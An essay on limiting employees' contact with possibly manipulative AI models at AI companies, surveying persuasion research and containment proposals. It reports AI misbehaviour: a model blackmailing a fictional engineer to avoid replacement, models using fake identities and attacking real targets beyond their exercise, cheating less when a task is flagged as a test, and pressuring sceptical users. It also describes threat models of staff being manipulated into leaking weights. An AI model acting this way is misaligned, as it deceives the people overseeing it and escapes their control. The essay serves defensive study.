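# Limiting human contact with AI systems that may be manipulative

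## The problem: who talks to a new model, and why that might be risky

Limits on human contact with AI systems are an AI company's rules about who may talk to a new model, for how long, through what channel and with what checks afterwards. The models are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to answer questions, write software and do office work. People read and act on what these models produce. If a model could change what its readers believe or do by unfair means, the company's own employees would be at risk first, because they use it before anyone outside does.

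In *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) argued that researchers had given plenty of attention to people who misuse persuasive AI but had neglected manipulation by misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. Before a company deploys a model internally, they want the company to make an explicit, evidence-backed case that the model will not harmfully manipulate staff.

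### The people in contact before release

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before any public release. The company puts the model to work as well as trying it out. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) reflects this in its definition, which covers models that perform "privileged tasks" within the lab. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, use a broader definition that covers any system a developer makes available only to its own organisation.

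This period can last a long time. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launching it. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Some models may never be released, as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out.

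Trainers are the first people to interact with a new model. They write examples for it to imitate, rate its answers and decide which behaviour to reinforce. A trainer who misunderstands the model could reward the wrong behaviour or let tainted material into its successor's training. Delaney and colleagues list interference with the training of later models among the main harms that internal use could cause, because the damage could compound over time and be hard to detect.

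Evaluators, some of whom work for outside organisations, test the model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. They may use a version without the public version's safety filters, because the filters would hide what the model can do. If the model misled an evaluator, the evaluator could judge it harmless, and colleagues who never ran the tests would rely on that judgment.

Engineers and researchers are probably the largest group. By early 2025, when Stix and colleagues wrote, AI systems were generating more than a quarter of Google's new code. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on Claude's "very active role in designing the next Claude". The same engineers often have access to the training systems, the security controls and the model's weights, which are the numbers that anyone with enough computing power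 could use to run a copy. If the model misled them, they could widen its permissions or hand over confidential information. The worst case that Dassanayake and colleagues consider is an employee copying the weights out of the company.

Managers may never type a word to the model, but they read reports that it wrote or helped to write, and use them to decide when to release it and how much to spend on safety. Some use AI more directly. Stix and colleagues quote Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, describing a routine in which "I think with AI and work with my colleagues". One forum post, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, argues that decision-makers in such cases will have every ordinary reason to trust the AI's advice and will find it hard to notice that some part of it is off, so the usual picture of a salesman with a pitch doesn't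 fit. "Exposed staff" therefore has to include employees who read a model's unedited output as well as those who converse with it, but not a manager who reads only an analyst's own account of the results.

Dassanayake and colleagues also describe a slower harm, in which many conversations shift a whole team's outlook until its members see safety checks as obstacles to progress. Engineers have no way to correct their colleagues' changed values that is comparable to patching a technical fault.

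Dassanayake and colleagues cite a simulated test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, facing replacement, tried to blackmail a fictional engineer 84% of the time. They judged it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 could carry out an advanced manipulation attack. *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident*, a later CNN report by Liu and Gold (2026), describes an Anthropic model that used fake identities to deceive real people during tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. Neither case involved staff who had worked with a model for months, which is the situation that contact rules address.

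### What the terms mean

Persuasion is changing what a person believes or does through communication, whether fair or unfair. A friend who talks you into seeing a dentist has persuaded you, whether she used facts or fear. Manipulation is unfair persuasion that works by misleading people or exploiting their biases, emotions or dependence. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) add in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* that manipulation tends to degrade people's decision-making, whereas rational persuasion gives them relevant facts and sound reasons.

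El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach, who uses rational persuasion when explaining the proven health benefits of exercise but manipulates a client when shaming them about their body. The same coach may do both in one session, and the researchers concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. A bad result also doesn't prove manipulation. Someone might persuade you, honestly and with good evidence, to give a child a nutritious meal that the child turns out to be allergic to. So if a company finds that an employee has changed their mind about a model, even for the worse, that alone doesn't show that the employee was manipulated.

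Deception means causing someone to hold a false belief, as when a seller falsely swears that a used car has never been in a crash. El-Sayed and colleagues treat it as a special case of manipulation. A person can also manipulate without deceiving, for example by playing on a relative's guilt while telling no lies. Dassanayake and colleagues also count bribes and threats as manipulation. Under the narrower definition, a threat is coercion rather than manipulation. The choice of definition matters in practice because a cap on hours of conversation may weaken slow persuasion but do very little about a threat.

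Exposure is a person's contact with a model's output, measured by time, repetition, volume and medium. You have far more exposure to an insurance agent who has come to dinner every Sunday for a year than to one who phoned you once, even if the dinner guest has never tried to sell you anything.

Superpersuasion is the ability to persuade people better than the best human persuaders can, but the term means little without a specified task and measure. A system might raise more money than the best charity fundraisers and still fail to persuade a security engineer. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports that in nine Google DeepMind studies with over 10,000 participants, success at manipulating people in one domain did not predict success in another.

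### Where the idea came from

Twenty years before today's chatbots, people who expected machines to outgrow human intelligence were already arguing about whether a developer could keep a dangerous AI "boxed" on a sealed computer and only talk to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, thought a sufficiently intelligent system would persuade its keeper to release it. He tested this over text chat in March and July 2002, first with Nathan Russell and then with David McFadzean. Yudkowsky played the AI, and the other man played the gatekeeper, who could release it. They had to talk for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper held out, Yudkowsky would pay him $10 in the first game and $20 in the second. Both gatekeepers let the AI out.

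Only the players know how the persuasion worked, because they agreed to keep it secret. In a mailing-list message, *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (2002), Yudkowsky explained that anyone who read a transcript would conclude that they would not have been convinced themselves. That may be true, but outsiders have nothing to examine, and the evidence comes from two games with the same persuader and no comparison group. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

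Later amateur games had mixed results. Tuxedage reports success in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating* describes a worse experience, and a commenter on that post claims never to have lost as gatekeeper. Players choose whether to write up their games, so no one can calculate a success rate from these accounts.

A reader might fairly object that I would be wrong to treat the score as the interesting part, because Yudkowsky also wrote rules for future games.

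Under those rules, the gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up and may not consult real friends. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can declare that the week has passed. The AI player also dictates the result of any test the gatekeeper runs. These rules remove protections that a company could give its staff, such as the freedom to stop, a second opinion, a night's sleep or an independent check. Yudkowsky suggested variants with a committee of gatekeepers and left them for others to try. Even taken at face value, then, the games concern one isolated person with sole authority, an arrangement a company can avoid.

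A decade later, the peer-reviewed article *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined an "Oracle AI", a system that only answers questions. It concluded that such a system might be safer than an unrestricted one but would remain potentially dangerous. The risk remains because a person still reads the answers.

In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) consider how to test artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean a system with human-level ability across most tasks. They point out that developers learn whether a system is safe by testing it, but the tests may themselves be unsafe. They argue that a containment system must enforce a policy on whom the AI may communicate with and through what medium, and that this policy should tighten as the AI grows more capable. Past some level of intelligence, they would forbid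 two-way conversation with an untrusted system, and past a higher level they would handle even its log files with great care. They based this partly on the 2002 role-play, which is weak evidence.

A year later, in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) looked more closely at the staff. They observed that ordinary security training has to reach laypeople across a large company, whereas only a very small number of people need to deal with an AGI directly, so a developer could screen and train them carefully. They added that these people might face "extremely clever trickery" and that nobody had yet explored countermeasures. They also expected competition to make developers abandon measures that severely hamper research, though less restrictive ones might survive, such as preventing the system from accumulating information about its researchers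 between runs.

The advantage Babcock and colleagues described depends on only a few people interacting with the model, but in practice many people do. Dassanayake and colleagues expect people in many roles and at many levels of the company to interact with an internal model. Screening a dozen evaluators is feasible, but screening every engineer who writes code with the model's help is a much larger undertaking. A company that wants the advantage therefore has to deliberately keep the group small, at least until the first tests are done.

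In 2025, contributors to internet forums on AI risk began proposing practical rules to address this worry. Some advised people, especially safety researchers, to talk directly with chatbots less, arguing that the longer someone argues with a skilled talker, the more influence the talker gains. Sceptical readers replied that a model with no memory of earlier conversations can hardly build influence over anyone across months. This objection is fair, but it applies only where the developer has switched memory off. Other contributors drafted rules for companies, including one that would let only a small dedicated staff talk to a newly trained model. Contributors supported both the advice and the company rules with reasoning and anecdotes, but no trials.

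### The measures, and three older fields

Six kinds of measure recur in these proposals. Time limits cap how long and how often one person talks to a model. Rotation replaces exposed staff on a schedule so that no one has prolonged contact. Narrow channels limit throughput (the amount of text a model sends a person in a given time) or the form its answers may take. Mediation places a person or a program between the model and those who act on its output. A related idea is a "warden", a second AI model that watches the conversation and privately warns the human of possible manipulation. Screening selects people for exposed work and checks whether they remain fit for it. Follow-up looks for later changes in these people, including after they move to other work.

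Experiments with AI can test parts of this list, but they have mostly measured other things. King cautions that the DeepMind studies took place in a controlled setting and do not necessarily predict real-world behaviour. Evidence about what happens to people over months or years has to come from cases where other humans influenced them.

Intelligence services have long tried to win over other countries' officials while protecting their own officers from the same treatment, so they have had to think about who is vulnerable and how long a posting should last. Cult researchers have studied recruits who came under intense personal influence, and what helped those who left to recover. Insider-threat programmes come closest to the situation in an AI company, because they deal with harm that people with authorised access do to their own organisation, knowingly or not. Delaney and colleagues treat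 AI misbehaviour and insider threats as separate dangers, but an employee whom a model has misled belongs under both, because a loyal member of staff is then using their access to further the model's aim.

Any lessons from these fields apply to AI only by analogy. A recruiter or a cult leader works on a limited number of people at a time and has to sleep, while a model can talk with a large part of a company's staff at once. But the company can read a model's conversations in full and switch it off, which no security service could do with a hostile recruiter.

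## The case for limiting contact, premise by premise

The argument for limiting contact has five premises:

1. Current models can change the minds of prepared adults.
2. Before people meet a new model, its developer cannot rule out that it will try to manipulate them.
3. Exposed staff hold powers that could do serious damage.
4. Expertise and awareness of the risk do not protect staff well enough.
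5. Limits cost less than the harm they prevent.

The first four premises closely follow Dassanayake and colleagues, who argue that a misaligned model would probably try to manipulate employees, that within a few years it would probably succeed against a company without specific defences, and that the result could be catastrophic. The fifth premise is separate, because a particular precaution's drawbacks can outweigh its benefits even when the danger is real.

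### How far current models can move people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that compared AI models with human persuaders. The researchers ran them between October 2025 and May 2026 and preregistered all four, publicly fixing their main analyses before collecting data. The experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

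Three of the experiments measured opinions. Paid online participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject, and the researchers counted only the change beyond that group's. The AI persuaders included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

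| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
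| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The researchers let them choose the issues and offered the best persuader a £1,000 prize. After the debaters lost to the AI, 43 of them came back for coaching with a tool that showed how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person's opinion and what the AI would have written in their place. Their scores rose by about a point, which could be chance. No individual human beat the AI's average. Of the people who had opposed a policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

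In the fourth experiment, people decided after the conversation how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. People who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more than the control group, and people who talked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21p more. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, though the sums were tiny.

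On these two tasks, current models persuade better than any human the researchers recruited. Most of the shift in opinion had faded when the researchers asked again months later.

This evidence doesn't support the word "prepared" in the first premise. Only the persuaders had prepared. The people they tried to persuade had signed up for paid surveys, and nobody told them whether their partner was a person or a machine. An engineer who knows that a model may be misaligned, and who can consult a colleague at the next desk, is in a different position.

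Hackenburg and colleagues had told their models to persuade by supplying information, whereas Google DeepMind's researchers tested unfair tactics directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the nine studies that King summarised. The 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. A third read one-sided information cards, and the rest discussed the subject with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. For about half of these conversations, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. For the other half, they gave it the goal and told it not to deceive.

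An automated judge found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of the model's replies about policy when the researchers had instructed it to use them, and in 8.8% when they had not. Yet the versions with and without those instructions did not differ significantly in how far they moved people on policy, and both did better than the cards. Results elsewhere were mixed. On health, the version with the instructions reversed more opinions, while the version without them did worse than the cards on one measure.

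Akbulut and colleagues also checked which tactics were correlated with belief change. People changed their beliefs less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it maligned other people. These are only correlations, and a model might appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting. Even so, a company that searches its transcripts for fear, guilt and false urgency will get a poor estimate of how much a model has influenced its staff. The studies don't show how AI compares with human persuaders, because they compared it with a set of cards, which is a weak baseline.

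Some of what these experiments measured must be people learning things, which is a serious objection to contact limits. A company benefits when a model gives a safety researcher good evidence that a test is badly designed, but a cap on hours would cut off that conversation as readily as a dishonest one.

However, the people in these experiments were bad at telling the difference. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people thought their partner had made things up. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, whether or not the claims were accurate. When they held a model to human speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. A model can also mislead with true claims. The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may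 be extremely persuasive* suggests that explicit lies may often be unnecessary, because highlighting some evidence and ignoring the rest can be enough.

So the objection changes what the limits should look like, but it doesn't remove the case for them. Checking a model's factual claims independently would stop many of the bad arguments and let the good ones through, which a time limit can't do.

### What tests cannot rule out

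Dassanayake and colleagues describe three arguments a company might make before letting staff use a model: the model lacks the skill to manipulate them, safeguards would stop it, or it would not try. In mid-2025 they thought companies could still rely on the lack of skill. The persuasion results since then make that argument harder to defend, at least for text conversations. They judged the existing methods for showing that a model would not try to be largely insufficient. Companies therefore have to rely mostly on safeguards, which include limits on contact.

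Dassanayake and colleagues point out that a realistic test for manipulation needs human participants, so some people must interact with the model before anyone knows whether doing so is safe. The test may need many participants. Their example of a suitable standard is 99% confidence that the model succeeds in fewer than one attempt in 1,000. To meet it, a company would have to run about 4,600 attempts for each type of task, with no successes.

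Average results can also hide manipulation that affects only some users. Dassanayake and colleagues cite an experiment in which models trained on user feedback learned to manipulate vulnerable users while behaving properly with others.

Another difficulty is that models increasingly treat their situation as a test. Anthropic looks for this by having an AI investigator examine a model's internal activity during automated audits, and a judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of being tested appeared to influence something the model chose to do. The forum writer cheema reported in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The post criticizes Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's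 behaviour, or even in which direction.

One small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum writer peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when peralice added a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and cheating on a task is very different from manipulating a colleague. But the result illustrates a more general worry raised by Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour. A system that can both deceive and recognise a test could look harmless during evaluation and act differently afterwards.

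A model can also cause harm by mistaking a real situation for a test. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) set Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with a live internet connection. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI's researchers then recreated the situation in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

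This matters for the second premise because nobody had asked the model to deceive anyone. Its goal was technical, and people were obstacles to it. AISI accepts that its own choices, such as leaving the internet connection on, partly enabled what happened.

Developers can also be slow to find out what their models have done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which models broke into outside systems during tests. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them. Anthropic found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, while gathering transcripts for an outside evaluator. A company that plans to let staff talk freely with a model and rely on its logs to catch problems should expect similar delays.

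None of this shows a model planning to manipulate its developer's employees, but the premise requires only that a developer can't rule that out, and the evidence for this is strong. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states, "Alignment is not solved," and developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended. However, developers also can't rule out manipulation by a model that would never harm anyone, and they probably won't be able to rule it out for any new model for some time. The premise therefore gives a company a reason to take some precautions but doesn't indicate how strict they should be.

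### What exposed staff could do

In the easiest case to imagine, a model bribes or blackmails an employee who can reach its weights. Dassanayake and colleagues add a case in which a model convinces an employee that the model deserves moral consideration and that the company's restrictions are wronging it. The employee then campaigns to lift them, sincerely believing this to be right. The researchers take no position on whether such a claim could be true. They also worry that a model could steer safety research away from promising lines of work, which wouldn't require anyone to break a rule.

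An obvious objection is that chatting about public policy for a quarter of an hour is very different from betraying an employer. Changing your mind about a policy has no personal consequences, and donating part of a £1 bonus costs very little. Someone who leaks a model's weights risks their career and possibly prison, and has to lie to colleagues they may like. An average shift of about 13 points on a survey scale is no evidence that anyone could persuade an engineer to steal those weights. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves describe the donation as low-stakes and warn that results may differ when more is at stake.

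That seems right about theft, and a company that fears only a stolen model should put its money into access controls. But most of the decisions that exposed staff make are small and feel like ordinary work. An evaluator decides whether an odd answer deserves a second look, a trainer picks the better of two replies, and an engineer lets the model read one more folder because the task seems to need it. These choices have almost no personal consequences, so they resemble the experiments much more closely than a betrayal does. Results on UK policy may not carry over to a security review, though, since Akbulut and colleagues found no reliable carry-over even from finance to health.

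A company can also weaken the third premise by taking powers away from exposed staff. If copying the weights requires two employees, and one of them never uses the model, misleading the other achieves much less. This may cost less than limiting contact, and it still works if the limits fail. It is less useful for the small decisions, because staff can't get a second signature for every judgement they make.

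### Whether expertise and awareness protect people

Professionals who use AI are given the standard advice to check its work. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who followed that advice. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment, while researchers logged all 4,339 of their prompts.

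Many of the consultants asked GPT-4 to justify its suggestions or pointed out problems. It first responded with more statistics supporting its original answer. If they pushed further, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but kept its recommendation. When they questioned it further, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with them. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

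The consultants' checking matters for contact rules because it increased their exposure to the AI they were trying to check. It answered each sceptical question with more argument. The researchers advise people to verify facts outside the chat, and a company could make this a rule immediately.

But the study is weak evidence that experts give in. Walsh reports how the model replied to questioning but not how many consultants accepted a wrong answer because of those replies. The education technology writer Stephen Downes objects that the researchers studied a model from 2023 and that their task may have had no correct answer. He adds that a business student might also defend an analysis against a sceptical professor, and nobody would think it sinister. Both points are fair. Newer models may admit mistakes more readily, or they may be more persuasive, and we can't tell which from a study of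 GPT-4.

Other evidence on awareness is indirect. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. In their own experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was only a little smaller among people who already knew the issue well. But a label naming the author as an AI is a mild warning, very different from a briefing that explains that the model may have its own goals and that the company wants to hear about anything odd.

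A person with relevant experience also held out in one real case. In the AISI exercise, Claude Mythos 5 used fake identities to press the maintainer of a public software project to approve malicious code. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the code did not get in. One failed attempt can't establish much either way. Maintainers are also used to reviewing contributions from strangers, and an engineer reading the output of a trusted in-house assistant may be less guarded.

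In 2025, Dassanayake and colleagues noted that researchers had not yet tested whether a model could manipulate people into disabling oversight or handing over sensitive data. Without such tests on trained staff, the fourth premise is best read as the claim that companies don't know how much protection expertise gives. They would be unwise to rely on it alone.

### The comparison with human advisers

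A commenter on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* raised the most interesting challenge to the whole argument. The commenter argued that governments already depend on technical advisers whose aims differ from their own. These advisers exaggerate the threats that their field studies and have political biases. They are influential but not irresistible, and democracies have survived them. The commenter expected AI advisers to cause problems of about the same size, unless leaders could no longer follow the issues even with help from rival advisers. The commenter added that developers would probably not let their models "say what they want" on the gravest questions. This leaves open the question of what catastrophic action an AI could talk people into that human advisers could not.

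The post's author replied that a biased human adviser has trouble reaching many decision-makers at once, and that the people being advised still do most of the important thinking, including weighing the adviser's incentives and talking to others who disagree. An AI could advise everyone and also summarise the documents and conversations they would use to check its advice. The author expected the danger to come from many individually harmless decisions rather than a single catastrophic one. One example was a leader who comes to distrust a good human adviser.

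The author was picturing systems that outperform people at every job that can be done remotely and that speed up AI research a hundredfold. For weaker systems, the comparison with human advisers is reassuring, but only if the company maintains certain conditions. Ministers can usually find another expert, whereas an engineer who uses one model to write code, review it and summarise the test results is relying on the same adviser for all three tasks. The objection is therefore strongest in a company where staff have sources of information that don't pass through the model.

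By the end of the exchange, the commenter and the author were closer to agreement. The commenter agreed that people would be tempted to defer to a very capable AI on every question of strategy, but thought "persuasion" was the wrong word for it. The author had already conceded that a model might not need exceptional rhetorical skill, since most of its influence would come from a record of being useful.

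If trust comes from results, an engineer can become dependent on a model without ever having a conversation with it. For example, after 200 of its code changes have worked, the engineer stops reading new ones closely. Limiting contact by capping chat time would do nothing to prevent this. It would be more effective to require that somebody read certain changes in full, however good the model's record.

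The persuasion experiments offer little help here, because they put strangers together for a few minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages can be unusually effective when they come from someone the reader already knows, and that an AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to people its audience trusts. A model that a company's employees have found useful for months may have more influence than any the researchers tested, but an employee's colleagues may also have more influence than the human persuaders did.

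### What limits cost and what they buy

The main drawback of limiting contact is that people get less work done. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* acknowledges that people who distrust a capable AI will be slower than those who trust it and may lose out to them. This affects AI companies more than most, because their engineers use the current model to build the next one and their rivals do the same.

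The fifth premise can be written as an inequality. A limit is worth having if

p × r × H > C

where p is the yearly chance that, without the limit, a model would manipulate staff into causing a serious harm, r is the share of that risk which the limit removes, H is the size of the harm and C is the yearly cost of the limit.

Suppose the harm would amount to £10 billion. A rule for a dozen evaluators that costs £1 million a year and removes 5% of the risk pays for itself if p is above 1 in 500. A rule for every engineer that costs £500 million and removes half the risk pays for itself only if p is above 1 in 10. These figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of p or r for any real company, but the comparison shows why someone could reasonably support strict limits for a few people and oppose moderate limits for everybody. Someone who thinks the harm could be far larger than £10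 billion will accept much more expensive rules. Dassanayake and colleagues appear to think this, since their example of a tolerable risk that a model copies itself out of the company is one in a million per year.

Limiting contact also gives a model fewer chances to manipulate people. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* argues that an AI needs to succeed only occasionally, while people may have to be vigilant all the time. If each attempt had a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, 1,000 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. Cutting contact by nine-tenths, to 100 attempts, would lower that chance to about 10%.

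The calculation, however, assumes that attempts are independent and that failures have no consequences. In a real company, people talk to each other, so a model that had tried and failed to manipulate several hundred employees would probably have been noticed long before it succeeded, provided that staff knew where to report it. A reporting line is a very small burden compared with keeping engineers away from their main tool.

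Contact also has some safety value. People who use a model every day are well placed to notice when it starts to behave strangely, so a company that keeps almost everyone away from it in the first weeks will hear about fewer problems. The company can partly make up for this by asking the few people who do have contact to write down what they see and share it with colleagues who don't.

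## Length and frequency of contact

A rule that limits time with a model has to specify what it counts. An evaluator who spends one long day with a model and an engineer who asks it a two-minute question every working day for a year both have about eight hours of contact, but only the engineer has had time to form a habit. The obvious measures are minutes per session, sessions per week and months of contact. It also matters whether the model keeps a memory of the person between conversations.

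Time limits are based on the assumption that influence grows with contact. Gausen says in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on AISI's research, that influence "accumulates with time and can increase over repeated exposure". The trials support this better for attachment to a model than for changes in opinion.

### A month of daily conversations

The most detailed evidence on attachment comes from AISI and the University of Oxford. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied 3,534 British adults, but only 2,028 of them talked to a model repeatedly, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The other 1,506 had a single conversation and answered more questions a month later.

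To vary a model's friendliness in precise steps, the researchers trained a "steering vector" for Llama-3.1-70B, an open model. A steering vector is a set of numbers that shifts a model's internal activity in a chosen direction. Adding the vector made the model warm and chatty, so that it joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the person. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers made five versions, with the vector's strength ranging from −1 to +1. They chose at random which version each person got, whether the person discussed personal or political subjects, and whether the model could see their earlier conversations.

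The researchers measured separation distress by asking participants each week how sad they felt when conversations ended. On a 100-point scale, distress was about 6 points higher with the warm versions than with the cold ones. It rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warm ones. The final week, when people were about to lose access, drove the rise, so it looks more like a reaction to an ending than a steady build-up.

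People also became more attached while enjoying the conversations less. In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had narrowed to 4 points. About 23% of participants came to want the model more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person would join this group.

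Attachment peaked at a dose of 0.5 and was lower at full strength, perhaps because so much warmth put people off. The researchers place the typical model released in 2025 at about 0.3, not far below the peak. A company therefore can't assume that users will become attached only to an extremely warm model.

Dassanayake and colleagues imagine an employee who comes to believe that the company's restrictions are wronging the model, and one result is relevant to that scenario. After a month with the warm versions, people's belief that AI really is conscious was about 5 points higher than after a month with the cold ones. A single conversation produced no detectable difference. In the month-long group, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their model, and their odds of doing so were about double those of people who had talked to it once. However, people were not randomly assigned to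 these two groups, so the comparison between them is only suggestive.

Total contact was also small, at most about three and a half hours in a month. An engineer who works with a model all day could exceed that in one morning. But engineers mostly talk to models about code, and participants who discussed personal subjects relied on the model more than those who discussed politics.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans, most of whom discussed personal matters with an AI every other day. Participants felt increasingly understood by the AI if it was neutral or sycophantic (inclined to agree with the user). By the end, users of the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask their friends and family. In the British trial, by contrast,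 participants felt less understood by the AI over time. The two trials used different models and schedules, and nobody has established which difference explains the contrasting results.

That finding matters because staff need advisers other than the model. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) found a related change within five days. Its 992 participants asked a model for relationship advice in daily sessions of 15 to 20 minutes and became more willing to act on its suggestions. In two of the three groups, they also became less comfortable asking other people for advice.

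Repeated contact can also be good for people. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a semester-long randomised trial of an AI designed to support well-being, loneliness fell faster among participants who used the AI than among those who did not.

### Whether persuasion builds up

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested slow persuasion directly in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and recruited American voters, who first used it for four weeks to get comfortable with it. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into groups. For one group, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

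After eight weeks, the opinions of the group exposed to covert persuasion had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Another group used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. Weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the covert effect.

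This is reassuring about a model that drops occasional hints, but exposure was low. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never had one of those conversations. Some participants' habits gave it more openings to raise the subject. The third with the most openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. Even the higher figure is less than one conversation a month. An engineer who discusses the same project with a model every day gives it far more chances to influence decisions about that project.

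Velez and colleagues report that people in the covert group were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and to think it was trying to persuade them. A company that asks its staff for such impressions might get an early warning of manipulation.

The effect of a single conversation fades. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In Hackenburg and colleagues' more recent contest with human experts, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 at follow-up.

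Influence could still build up if new conversations topped up old ones. Suppose each conversation shifts an opinion by an amount a, 40% of any shift survives for a month, and the shifts simply add together. With one conversation a month, the total levels off at

a / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.7a

With one conversation a week, about 80% of the shift remains by the next one, so the total levels off at nearly 5a. Real shifts in opinion are unlikely to add up so neatly, since an argument probably adds less the second time someone hears it. To know whether a weekly limit would help, a company needs to know how much the fifth persuasive conversation adds after the fourth. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of conversations with 770 Italian adults over four rounds, could help answer this.

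### Delusions in long conversations

Some people have developed delusions, which are fixed beliefs that don't yield to contrary evidence, during heavy chatbot use. Journalists have called these cases "AI psychosis". They matter for contact rules because a model could contribute to a delusion without aiming to manipulate anyone.

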